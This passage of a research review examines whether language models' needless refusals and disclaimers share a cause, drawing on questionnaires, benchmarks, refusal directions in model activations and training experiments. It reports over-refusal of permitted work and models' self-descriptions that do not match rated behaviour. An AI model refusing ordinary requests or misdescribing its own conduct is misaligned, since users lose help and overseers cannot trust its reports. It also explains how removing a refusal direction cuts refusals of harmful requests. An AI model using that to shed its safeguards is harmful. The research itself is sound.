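*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) gave 25 models from 17 developers a new 300-item questionnaire about habits on which chatbots differ, such as needless refusals, disclaimers and flattery. On 240 items, the model rated its agreement with a statement from 1 to 5. The other 60 were short scenarios with four possible responses. Each model answered every item 30 times, in a separate conversation each time.

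A factor analysis of the 240 statements produced five factors. The last column shows how each one correlates with guardedness, the factor closest to over-refusal.

| Factor | What a high score means | Correlation with guardedness |
|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | Refuses ambiguous requests | – |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers of help | 0.06 |
| Deference | Stays within the request and withholds judgement | 0.09 |
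| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | 0.09 |
| Boldness | Is original, confident and opinionated | −0.08 |

Models that describe themselves as quick to refuse are no more likely than others to describe themselves as fond of disclaimers. Contreras included the statement "I add safety warnings or disclaimers to responses that may not need them" among those meant to measure refusal, but answers to it correlated with answers about disclaimers and preambles, not with answers about refusing.

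Refusing is less clearly separate from withholding judgement. Statements about presenting two options neutrally, or keeping one's own perspective out of a reply, belong to guardedness. Three statements about engaging with sensitive or dangerous topics belong to deference, and disagreeing with them raises the deference score.

The low correlation between guardedness and deference also depends on the method. When Contreras averaged each model's answers to the statements in a factor, the two scores correlated at −0.64. A model's tendency to agree with statements could contribute to this, because agreement raises the score on all 16 guardedness statements and lowers it on all 26 deference statements. But Contreras found gaps of at most 0.22 points between statements worded in opposite directions, so this tendency may not fully explain the correlation.

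The five factors were nearly identical when Contreras compared the first 15 runs with the last 15. This shows that the models answer consistently, but other models might still produce different factors. Leaving out OpenAI's four models changed the verbosity factor considerably. The factors also fit the answers poorly, with a CFI of 0.65, below the minimum of 0.90 that Contreras had set in advance. With only 25 models, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.2, so a moderate link between refusing and adding disclaimers remains possible.

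### Self-descriptions and rated behaviour

Contreras also tested whether the self-descriptions match what models do. The 25 models replied five times to each of 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for a thriller scene about a fake driving licence. Three language models judged all 2,500 replies, and human raters judged 300 of them. The raters judged guardedness by whether the AI "held back from fully engaging with what was asked".

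Human and model raters largely agreed about which models were guarded, with a correlation of 0.63. The models' descriptions of themselves had a correlation of −0.14 with the human ratings. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. Self-descriptions matched human ratings best on verbosity, with a correlation of 0.40, but even there the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70.

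The separation between refusing and adding disclaimers is therefore a finding about how models describe themselves. It may not hold even for other kinds of questionnaire, because the scenarios and the agree-or-disagree statements about the same habit ranked models in unrelated ways.

*The Personality Illusion* had already found that models' answers to human personality questionnaires do not reliably predict their behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* objects that such studies ask about broad traits, which only weakly predict specific actions even in people, and that they measure answers and behaviour in separate conversations. Contreras asked about specific habits, so the first objection is weaker here, but the second still applies.

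A better test would use only the ratings of behaviour to check whether the models rated as most guarded were also rated as highly verbose. Contreras does not report those correlations. They would be hard to interpret because a guarded reply can be a refusal or a hedged answer, and the verbosity rating covers any unrequested information, including harmless background.

### Refusals and disclaimers on the same texts

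*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) scored hedging and refusing separately. Staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use language models to translate and summarise rulings, some of which describe sexual or violent crimes in detail. The researchers chose 100 such passages, most of them about sexual offences or the abuse of children, and sent five models 15,600 requests each. They counted a disclaimer only if the model also did the task.

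| Model | Refused summaries | Refused translations | Summaries with disclaimers | Translations with disclaimers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B (OpenAI) | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 7.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 26.5% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3 32B (Alibaba) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The five models include every combination: refusals without disclaimers, disclaimers with almost no refusals, both, and neither. When we average the two tasks, refusals and disclaimers correlate at about −0.5, but five models are far too few to establish a negative relation. They do show that a model can have either habit without the other.

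Refusals and disclaimers also vary separately within Llama. When asked to translate into French, it refused 13.6 percent of requests and added disclaimers to 8.7 percent. For German, it refused only 1.9 percent but added disclaimers to 11.7 percent. After the researchers altered Llama so that it no longer refused these requests, most of its disclaimers remained.

All these passages come from criminal law, so the study cannot show whether the same models behave the same way in politics or medicine. *Clash of Languages* recorded both refusals and hedging in political answers, so its data could show whether the three models that produced most of the refusals also hedge more than the other eight.

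### Medical disclaimers

In medicine, two common forms of hedging don't always go together. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models with requests for advice on 19 mental health cases, each written as if by a clinician, a relative or the person concerned. Of the 35,055 replies, 85 percent recommended consulting a professional, but only 11 percent included a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model is not a doctor. Much of the advice to consult a professional is sensible, so these rates include appropriate hedging as well as needless hedging.

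These are the rates for six of the models when the question came from the person concerned:

| Model | Recommends a professional | Adds a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 99% | 91% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 100% | 4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 62% | 1% |

Models differ greatly in how often they add disclaimers, even when they come from the same developer. This doesn't seem to be related to how often they refuse. Claude Haiku 4.5, the strictest model in Jordan's tests on OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject, added almost no disclaimers here.

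Medical disclaimers have become rarer. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found them in 26.3 percent of answers to medical questions in 2022 but only 0.97 percent in 2025. For medical images, the rate fell from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025. The 11 percent that Flathers and colleagues found doesn't show a reversal, because they asked different questions and a few models account for much of the total. More than half of the models they tested added disclaimers to fewer than 2 percent of replies.

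Needless refusals seem to have fallen over the same years, judging from the XSTest results for Llama 2 and for Jordan's newer models. A fair test has to compare models of similar age, because two behaviors that decline together will correlate in any sample that mixes old and new models, even if they are unrelated within each generation. One lenient model family can make unrelated harm categories correlate in a similar way.

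### Doubt about facts and concern about harm

Some hedges express doubt about the facts, and others express concern about what the user might do. Answering the question about chlamydia tests, a model might say the interval depends on the type of test, or it might warn against casual sex. Contreras's verbosity factor combines the two, since it includes statements about safety warnings and one about expressing uncertainty despite having a clear best guess.

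Advice to see a professional can have either source. Flathers and colleagues found that models gave it in 95 percent of replies to patients and relatives, but in only 66 percent of replies to clinicians. The symptoms and their severity were the same in every version, which suggests that doubt about the facts is not the main reason for the gap. But only the clinician's version named the diagnosis, so models may have been less certain when they answered the others. Clinicians also have less use for a referral.

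Refusals have the same two sources. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions with supporting documents, after introducing flaws such as contradictions or missing facts. The models had to answer, or decline and give the reason. In the single-document test, GPT-4o declined more than 60 percent of the questions it could still have answered.

The same model, GPT-4o, refused only 0.44 percent of ordinary medical questions in *HealMed* (2026), a test in nine languages. The contrast with *RefusalBench* suggests that declining because of poor information and declining out of concern about harm are different tendencies, though *RefusalBench* explicitly offered models the option to decline. The benchmark study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also suggests this, since it found a near-zero correlation between truthfulness and refusal strictness.

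When a request is harmful, models rarely attribute a refusal to a lack of ability. Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and classified the refusals by their stated reasons:

| Stated reason | Share of refusals |
|---|---|
| The request is unethical, harmful or illegal | 70% |
| None | 23% |
| The model's rules forbid it | 6% |
| The model is unable to do it | 1% |

Stated reasons can be unreliable, as the Oversight Board found with political flyers, but the refusals were also worded firmly. Li and colleagues looked for phrases that make a refusal sound less certain and found none in any model. Apologies have also become rare, falling from more than 90 percent of refusals in OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 to between 0 and 4 percent in models from early 2026.

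These results describe only how models refuse, so they cannot show whether a model that refuses bluntly also hedges when it answers. Refusals of sexual and violent requests were worded similarly, while those about specialised advice and self-harm each had their own style. A model could vary its wording by subject and still apply a single threshold for refusing to all of them.

### How scoring can merge or split the two habits

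Researchers disagree about whether to count a partly helpful reply as a refusal. In the study by Li and colleagues, 39 percent of refusals included substantial help with something safer than the original request. *HealMed* counts a refusal only when a model declines and provides no substantive information, so it would not count many of those replies. This strict rule helps explain why none of its four models had a refusal rate above 0.44 percent. With so little variation, a study could hardly detect even a strong link with hedging.

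A broad definition of refusal has the opposite effect. Suppose that four models refuse 10, 10, 30 and 30 percent of harmless prompts and hedge heavily on 10, 30, 10 and 30 percent. The two rates are uncorrelated. If a judge labels heavily hedged answers as refusals, the reported refusal rates become 20, 40, 40 and 60 percent. These correlate with the hedging rates at 0.71, but only because the hedged answers now count toward both rates.

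Keyword rules can mistake disclaimers for refusals. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) counts any reply containing "as an AI" or "as a language model" as a refusal, though these phrases also introduce disclaimers. By this count, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model refused 633 times on a set of medical exam questions, and only 50 times after training for a warmer tone. The training may have reduced refusals, disclaimers or both.

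Contreras tried a word list that mixed refusal phrases with advice to consult a doctor or call a crisis line. People rated models that used more of these phrases as less guarded, with a correlation of −0.42 between phrase use and guardedness ratings, so Contreras did not use the list as evidence.

Scoring can also hide a real link. Suppose that models differ in a single trait, and that each has two thresholds on the same scale of apparent danger. It hedges above the lower threshold and refuses above the higher one. If apparent danger follows a normal curve and the thresholds are always one standard deviation apart, five models of increasing caution might respond to harmless prompts like this:

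| Model | Answers plainly | Hedges | Refuses | Hedged share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| B | 84% | 14% | 2% | 14% |
| C | 50% | 34% | 16% | 41% |
| D | 16% | 34% | 50% | 68% |
| E | 2% | 14% | 84% | 86% |

One trait determines both hedging and refusing, but their rates correlate at only about 0.2 because the most cautious model refuses so often that it has few answers left to hedge. Dividing the number of hedged replies by the number of answers, as in the last column, raises the correlation with refusals to 0.96.

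This problem cannot explain the results from the Swiss court texts, because no model there refused more than 15 percent of the requests. On summaries, GPT-OSS refused about as often as model C, so if the real models resembled the invented ones, it would have hedged on roughly a third of them. It added no disclaimers, while Gemma added them to a quarter of its translations and almost never refused. The models must therefore differ in more than their general level of caution. They may treat the same passages as sensitive but respond differently, for example because one developer trained its model to decline and another trained its model to answer with a warning.

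## What models' internal activity shows

Correlations between models cannot show how a single model works, so researchers also record a model's internal activity while it processes a request. They can do this only with open models, and the studies below use small ones, with roughly 2 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Much larger models could be organised differently.

### Refusal directions and cosine similarity

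A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents the text so far as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. To find a refusal direction, researchers average the activations for requests that the model refuses, do the same for requests that it answers, and subtract:

refusal direction = average for refused requests − average for answered requests

The result is another list of numbers, called a direction, which describes how the model's activity typically differs between the two groups. Most studies compare harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless ones that it answers, so the direction reflects the harmfulness of the request as well as the refusal.

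Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions u and v agree:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (|u| |v|)

Here |u| is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. Identical directions have a similarity of 1, directions at right angles 0, and opposite directions −1. Google's Gemma 2 9B uses lists of 3,584 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large almost always have a similarity within 0.05 of zero. A similarity of 0.4 is far above chance, but two directions with that similarity still have most of each direction unshared.

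### From one direction to eleven

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues argued that refusal depends on a single direction in a model's internal activity. Adding this direction made the model refuse harmless requests, and it refused far fewer harmful ones when the direction was removed. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* repeats the removal test on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, where refusals of harmful requests fell from 68 to 20 percent. If one direction governed all refusals, over-caution about sex and over-caution about politics would probably share a mechanism.

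But Arditi and colleagues treated all harmful requests as one class. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 7B. Six kinds concern safety or policy, including hate speech, crime and unqualified professional advice. Four cover requests that are incomplete, have no determinable answer, exceed the model's abilities or treat the model as a person. The last kind comes from XSTest.

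The directions typically had similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6, and some were close to zero. Sampling error can't explain this, because directions computed from different samples of the same kind had average similarities above 0.95. These are some of the values for Gemma:

| Reason for refusal | Hate speech | Crime | Inappropriate topics | Professional advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.92 | – | – | – |
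| Inappropriate topics | 0.86 | 0.81 | – | – |
| Professional advice | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 | – |
| No determinable answer | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Incomplete request | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

The low values mostly come from comparing refusals on safety grounds with refusals of unclear or impossible requests. The directions for the four domains of harm are much more alike. If each consisted of one shared component plus an unrelated specific part, the similarity between two domains would be the product of their loadings on the shared component, like the correlations in the four-domain example at the start of this report. Loadings of 0.96 for hate speech, 0.94 for crime, 0.88 for inappropriate topics and 0.81 for professional advice reproduce all six similarities to within 0.04.

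Professional advice has the lowest loading and the closest links to the unclear and impossible requests. We would expect this if the model declines requests for professional advice partly because it is not a doctor or lawyer, and only partly because the requests seem dangerous. Medical caution might then be somewhat separate from caution about violence, but this result comes from one model, and the category also covers professions other than medicine.

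The method may exaggerate how alike the four domains are. Their harmful requests all come from SORRY-Bench, while the harmless ones come from a different collection, so any difference in style between the two collections affects all four directions. A direction computed from safety refusals in a third collection had similarities of 0.81 to 0.89 with the four, so the wording of SORRY-Bench is probably not the main reason they are alike. But that comparison used the same pool of harmless requests, which could still explain some of the similarity.

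### What happens when researchers strengthen a direction

Joad and colleagues then tested whether different directions affect different refusals. They used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, chosen so that the unaltered model refused half of each group. Gemma refused at least 92 percent of the harmful requests and at least 93 percent of the harmless ones when they strengthened any of its 11 directions. Results were similar in Llama and Qwen, except that the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen.

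The directions did change how the models refused. When Gemma was asked how to steal money from an old lady, one direction made it reply that it was a text-based AI without a body. The direction for professional advice made it say that the theft was illegal and that it was not a lawyer.

An intervention this strong can hide real differences between the directions, because the model refuses almost everything whichever one is used. At a moderate strength, Gemma refused between 91 and 99 percent of harmful requests with every direction, but its refusals of harmless requests varied widely. It refused 82 percent of them with the direction for professional advice, 60 to 66 percent with the directions for the other three domains of harm, and about 40 percent with the directions for unclear and impossible requests. So the directions are not interchangeable, even if they all lead to refusal.

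When Joad and colleagues removed a direction derived from safety refusals, Gemma refused almost no requests in the four domains of harm, but still refused about a third to nearly half of the requests it had previously declined as unclear or impossible. Refusals across the domains of harm therefore seem to depend on a common component, while other refusals seem to depend partly on something else.

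### A shared core of features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain why different directions have such similar effects. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activity down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features respond to a recognisable theme, such as harassment or requests to transcribe audio. For each kind of refusal, the researchers ranked Gemma's 16,384 features by how much more often they were active for refused requests than for answered ones, then compared the top 1,000 in each list.

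All 11 lists shared a large core of features, and a smaller number of features appeared in only one or a few lists. Some of these less common features are associated with a style, such as short replies saying that the model doesn't understand, and others with a domain, such as legal disclaimers.

The size of the shared core is uncertain. The paper reports 878 to 893 features common to all 11 lists, depending on the layer, but some pairs of lists in its tables share only 731 to 787. Features common to all 11 lists must also be common to every pair, so the two sets of figures can't both be right. Even the lower figures are far above the 61 or so features that two random lists would share. But if fewer than 1,000 features were more active for refused requests, irrelevant features would fill the rest of each 1,000-feature list, and the same ones could appear in every list. Much shorter lists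 would be a better test of the shared core.

A shared core would make both sides partly right. Suppose that a model's activity has three independent axes: one for refusal, one for sexual content and one for political content. The directions for sexual and political refusals might then be:

| Direction | Refusal axis | Sexual axis | Political axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual refusals | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
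| Political refusals | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

The two directions have a similarity of 0.49/0.98 = 0.5, in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues found. If only the refusal axis determines whether the model refuses, strengthening either direction raises refusals of every subject equally. Arditi and colleagues would then be right that one adjustment can control refusal in general, and Joad and colleagues would also be right that the model represents different refusals differently.

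Even if a model's refusals all share one axis of internal activity, over-caution need not be a single trait. A sexual request might move one model far along that axis and a political request hardly at all, while another model might show the opposite pattern. Both models would use the same mechanism to refuse but differ in which subjects trigger it. This could explain why Claude 3 Opus refused far fewer harmless sexual requests than Claude 3 Sonnet but was about as strict on everything else. Artificially pushing a model's activity along the shared axis bypasses the triggers, so it can't show how sensitive the model is to each subject.

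### Separating the subject from the refusal

In the example, the numbers on the sexual and political axes may reflect only the subject of the request and have nothing to do with refusal. The same problem affects any direction found by comparing refused requests on one subject with answered requests on others.

Joad and colleagues checked whether topic could explain the differences between their 11 kinds of refusal. Requests about politics and law appeared in all 11, and requests about technology and about health in 10 each, so the kinds don't correspond neatly to topics. The researchers also rewrote requests to keep the topic but invite a different reason for refusing, then computed new directions. One rewrite clearly worked, raising refusals that cited the model's own limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three others raised the intended kind of refusal from 26 to between 30 and 33, which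 could easily be chance, and two had no such effect.

These checks suggest that the directions reflect reasons for refusing as well as topics. They cannot show whether refusals about hate speech and crime differ in more than topic, because those categories are themselves topics.

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, controlled for topic more directly. They wrote pairs of requests with nearly the same subject and wording, only one of which was harmful. For example, one request asked for a plan to grow illegal cannabis indoors and its partner asked for a plan to grow tomatoes. For each of 11 categories of harm, they used 100 pairs to compute a direction in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They also computed a general harm direction from pairs in all categories, then subtracted the general part from each category's direction:

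specific part = v − (v · g)g

Here v is the category's direction, g is the general direction scaled to a length of 1, and v · g is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. If g is the first axis in the earlier example, the specific part of the direction (0.7, 0.7, 0) is (0, 0.7, 0).

The researchers added each category-specific part to the model's activity as it read harmless requests, and asked the model whether each request could cause harm. The parts for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence increased "harmful" judgements the most in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violations had smaller effects, and those for political campaigning and financial advice had little or none. The order of the categories by effect was nearly the same across models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

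The models' rankings were less alike for refusals, with rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.80. The specific part for adult content caused more refusals than any other in Gemma and Qwen but ranked fifth in Llama. In Qwen, the part for hate and violence raised harmful judgements by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0 percent of the harmless requests. With the part for illegal activity, harmful judgements rose by only 5.1 points, yet the model refused 7.1 percent of those requests. A model can therefore judge a request more harmful without being much more likely to refuse it, and the strength of the link between the two depends on the subject.

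The result for adult content may still partly reflect topic. In one pair, the harmful request is for a pornographic screenplay and the harmless one is for a romantic drama, so the two also differ in how sexual they are. The part specific to adult content may just represent sexual content. If so, the experiment shows that the models treat sexual content as a sign of harm even in harmless requests, which could easily cause needless refusals of requests about sex.

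Park and colleagues also found that most of the subject-specific parts increased activity along the general harm direction in later layers, although they had no overlap with it where the researchers added them. Signals about particular subjects thus seem to feed into a general signal of harm. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, similarly found that features for particular harms activate a small set of features that govern refusal across seven categories.

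This arrangement resembles the mixture of general and specific factors that the OR-Bench refusal rates suggested. Retraining that alters the general signal could change how cautious the model is on every subject, but the change might be limited to one subject if retraining alters only what activates that signal.

### Refusing for lack of knowledge

Models also decline requests because they don't know the answer, and in GPT-4o this tendency seemed separate from safety refusals. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether the two kinds of refusal share a mechanism.

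One study used 213 sets of four similar requests. In one set, the user asks for a phone number. A model should refuse to give a fictional character's number because none exists, and a private individual's because sharing it would invade their privacy. The two control requests ask for the number of the Library of Congress and of a building's management office. Subtracting the model's internal activity on the controls from its activity on the other two requests gives one direction for knowledge and one for safety, while keeping the topic and wording nearly constant.

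In six models, the similarity between the two directions was 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where it was highest. Three of the models were standard versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and the other three were versions the researchers had trained to refuse for both reasons. Two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, gave similar results.

Son and colleagues also report that each of the two directions has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line halfway between them. This follows from the similarity between the directions, so it adds no new evidence. If both have length 1 and their similarity is s, the component is √((1 + s)/2), which is 0.95 when s is 0.79. Even for unrelated directions, where s is 0, it would be 0.71.

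A further test showed that the overlap is uneven. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell safety refusals from their controls, using only the model's activity. Without further training, it also separated knowledge refusals from their controls with 80 to 86 percent accuracy. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals was only 58 to 63 percent accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50 percent. The directions for the two kinds of refusal were most alike between a quarter and halfway through the models' layers and differed most near the end. Son and colleagues conclude that refusal is determined first and the specific reason for it afterwards.

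The matched wording may have made the two kinds of refusal look more alike than they usually are. The sets cover subjects such as fraud, cyberattacks and biological risks, so a request about something fictional can still sound dangerous. If a model refuses such a request partly for safety reasons, the directions will overlap, and a classifier trained on safety refusals will also detect the supposed knowledge refusals. Sets about harmless subjects, such as history, would avoid this problem.

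Still, the results suggest how two separate tendencies could share some internal mechanisms. GPT-4o might have a low threshold for declining when information is poor and a high one when a medical question sounds risky, even if both decisions produce the same internal signal.

A model's stated reason for refusing can also change while its decision stays the same. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, computed one direction from harmful requests and another from questions about the model's own instructions. In Gemma 2 9B, two closely related directions had a similarity of only 0.25. Adding the direction for harmful requests while the model processed ten questions about its instructions raised its use of safety language from 2.55 to 10.37 expressions per 100 tokens (words or parts of words). The model usually still refused, but its stated reason was now that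 the information could cause harm. The effect also appeared in the smaller Gemma 2 2B, but the researchers tested no other family of models. This result is another reason not to infer separate mechanisms from differently worded refusals.

### Needless refusals

The directions described so far mostly come from justified refusals, and needless refusals may have a different structure. Finding a direction for needless refusals would require comparing harmless requests that the model refuses with harmless requests that it answers. Joad and colleagues appear to have computed their "over-refusal" direction by comparing XSTest's harmful questions with its harmless ones, so it doesn't isolate needless refusals.

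A separate analysis of a larger collection did isolate needless refusals. Their direction had a similarity of only about 0.10 with the direction for refusals of harmful requests. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* reports much higher similarities. On Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity was 0.41 in the first set of prompts and 0.67 in a larger one. On Gemma 3 4B, it was 0.90.

Estimates of the similarity between refusals of harmless requests and justified refusals range from 0.10 to 0.90, so we can't say in general how closely the two are related. Differences in the prompts may explain part of this range. If a model mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one, its activity should closely resemble that of a justified refusal. If it recognises the request as harmless but still refuses, the similarity should be lower, because the direction for harmful requests also contains the recognition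 of harm.

Needless refusals may not all share a direction. Joad and colleagues computed a direction from 23 needless refusals in XSTest and compared it with two directions from the larger collection. It was more similar to the direction for refusals of harmful requests (0.53) than to the one for needless refusals (about 0.15). This could mean that over-refusal has several causes, but 23 refusals are too few to be sure.

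*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* presents a similar argument about tasks. The researchers gave Llama sensitive texts to translate, classify by sentiment or process in other ways. In the middle layers, the model's activity differed mainly by task, and needless refusals stayed close to the answered requests for the same task instead of forming a group of their own. The researchers then computed a direction for each task and measured how well one direction could represent them all:

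| Model | Refusals of harmful requests | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

One direction represents needless refusals much less well in Llama but only slightly less well in the other two models, so the researchers treat their conclusion about these refusals as established only for Llama.

Llama's needless refusals also depend on a component they share with justified ones. When the researchers removed the direction for refusals of harmful requests, needless refusals fell from 55 to 25 percent, and refusals of harmful requests from 65 to 20 percent. If over-refusal had a purely separate mechanism, removing that direction would have left needless refusals unchanged.

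Llama's refusal rate for harmless requests varied greatly by task. It refused 37 percent of requests to translate and 24 percent of requests to list keywords, but fewer than 2 percent of requests to label parts of speech or shuffle words. Needless refusals therefore depend on more than the subject of the text.

None of these studies computes separate directions for needless refusals about sex, politics, violence and medicine. Doing so would require refused and answered requests on the same subject and for the same task, so that topic and task cancel out in the subtraction. Researchers could then compare the four directions and measure how strongly harmless requests on each subject activate what they have in common. The main obstacle is finding enough refusals, since newer models rarely refuse XSTest's harmless questions.

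## What happens when training changes caution in one place

Training experiments test more directly whether different kinds of caution share a cause. Researchers train a model to be more or less cautious about some requests, then check for spillover, which is any change in its replies to other requests.

### Refusals tied to single words

The clearest evidence of narrow effects comes from *Refuse without Refusal* (September 2026), in which Kim and Kim trained four open models on 1,024 ordinary requests and 256 harmful ones. They started from base models, which have learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, so that a developer's earlier safety training would not affect the results. Most training answers to harmful requests gave a stock refusal, such as an apology for being unable to help, followed by a reason, such as that counterfeiting is illegal.

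In one experiment, the researchers removed the stock refusals and kept only the reasons. They put a stock refusal back into about 51 of the 256 answers, all to requests containing one chosen word: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot". They trained a separate version of each model for each word and tested every version on 50 harmless requests per word.

The table shows how many percentage points the share of answered requests fell compared with a version trained without stock refusals. The figures are averages over the four models.

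| Word in the harmless request | Stock refusals attached to the same word | Stock refusals attached to another word |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 15.0 | 1.6 |
| Kill | 11.5 | 2.5 |
| Money | 21.0 | 14.6 |
| Steal | 23.0 | 7.4 |
| Shoot | 13.5 | 2.5 |
| Average | 16.8 | 5.7 |

The effect was mostly narrow. For each word in each model, the version with stock refusals attached to that word answered the fewest harmless requests containing it, or tied for the fewest. Each request counts for 2 points, so some of the smaller drops could be due to chance, but chance is very unlikely to produce the same pattern in all 20 cases.

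About 6 of the 17 points were spillover that appeared whichever word had the stock refusals, and the other 11 were specific to the word. Most of the spillover affected requests about money. Llama-3.1-8B's answer rate on these requests fell from 60 to 42 percent in all four versions trained on other words. Kim and Kim describe the results for other words as largely unchanged and do not discuss this exception.

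A word is much narrower than a domain. "Kill" and "shoot" both suggest violence, yet training models to give stock refusals to requests containing one of these words lowered the rate of answers to requests containing the other by only about 4 points. The models seem to have learned to react to the word rather than to violence in general. But a harmless request about where to shoot a good photo has nothing to do with violence, so the experiment can't show whether caution would spread between requests that are about violent subjects.

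### Reasons without stock refusals

Kim and Kim's main experiment changed caution much more broadly. It compared models trained on stock refusals with reasons against models trained on the reasons alone. The table shows the percentage of requests each model answered. MaliciousInstruct is a set of harmful requests.

| Model | XSTest, refusal and reason | XSTest, reason only | MaliciousInstruct, refusal and reason | MaliciousInstruct, reason only |
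|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 71 | 2 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 49 | 75 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44 | 68 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37 | 65 | 2 | 3 |

All four models answered many more harmless questions, and some answered slightly more of the harmful ones. On AdvBench, the share of harmful requests they answered changed by at most 3 points in either direction. On four other sets, which include requests worded to get around safety training, the models trained on reasons alone answered a smaller share, by about 1 point on average.

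Llama's figures in the table correspond to a rise in c from about −1.2 to −0.5 and a rise in d′ from about 1.8 to 2.1, so the model became much less strict and perhaps a little better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Repeating the same opening seems to matter more than what the opening says. When Kim and Kim began every reason with "Thank you for asking!", Llama answered only 44 percent of XSTest's harmless questions, almost as few as with the stock refusals. With 15 differently worded refusals, it answered 55 percent. A model may easily learn to associate a fixed opening with dangerous-sounding words, and once it has produced the opening, it continues with the kind of warning that followed it in training. Reasons that named the requested action worked best, with Llama answering 80 percent of the questions.

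The training data contained no harmless questions that look harmful and did not focus on any particular subject, so one feature of the answers affected over-caution across a varied set of questions. However, Kim and Kim do not break down the XSTest results by type of question, and some types may have improved far more than others.

### Harmless details that trigger refusals

Refusals can also spread through details that harmful and harmless requests share. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o remove the harm from harmful training requests and keep the rest, which they call a refusal trigger. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. GPT-4o then rewrote each trigger three times, moving further from the original. The filing cabinet request ended up as one about how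 to obtain documents safely from an office.

The researchers took a Llama 3 model from which someone had removed most refusals and trained it to refuse the harmful requests. It then refused 71 percent of the triggers, 71 percent of the closest rewrites, 64 percent of the next closest and 45 percent of the most distant. Before training, it had refused no more than 4 percent of any group. Refusals became less common as requests grew less similar to the training data, but they were still common in the most distant group.

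Some of the spillover went much further, to subjects unrelated to harm. Its extent depended on the harmless examples in the training data and on the training method. The researchers compared a general collection of about 22,000 harmless examples with a matched set of 248 that they built from the refusal triggers. They also compared training on example answers with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out replies and receives a reward for good ones. The table shows the percentage of harmless requests that the Llama 3 model refused.

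| Training | Maths problems | Database queries | OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.8 | 16.8 |
| Example answers, general harmless data | 95.8 | 99.1 | 99.9 |
| Example answers, matched harmless data | 1.0 | 5.4 | 59.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, general harmless data | 0.0 | 2.1 | 98.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, matched harmless data | 0.0 | 1.3 | 57.1 |

How far refusals spread depends partly on how the training contrasts harmful and harmless requests. In the second row, they spread even to school mathematics. But the same model, trained on the same harmful requests, refused almost none of the maths problems when the harmless data matched the harmful data or when the researchers used reinforcement learning. The second row is therefore not enough to show that a model has a single level of caution that training raises for everything.

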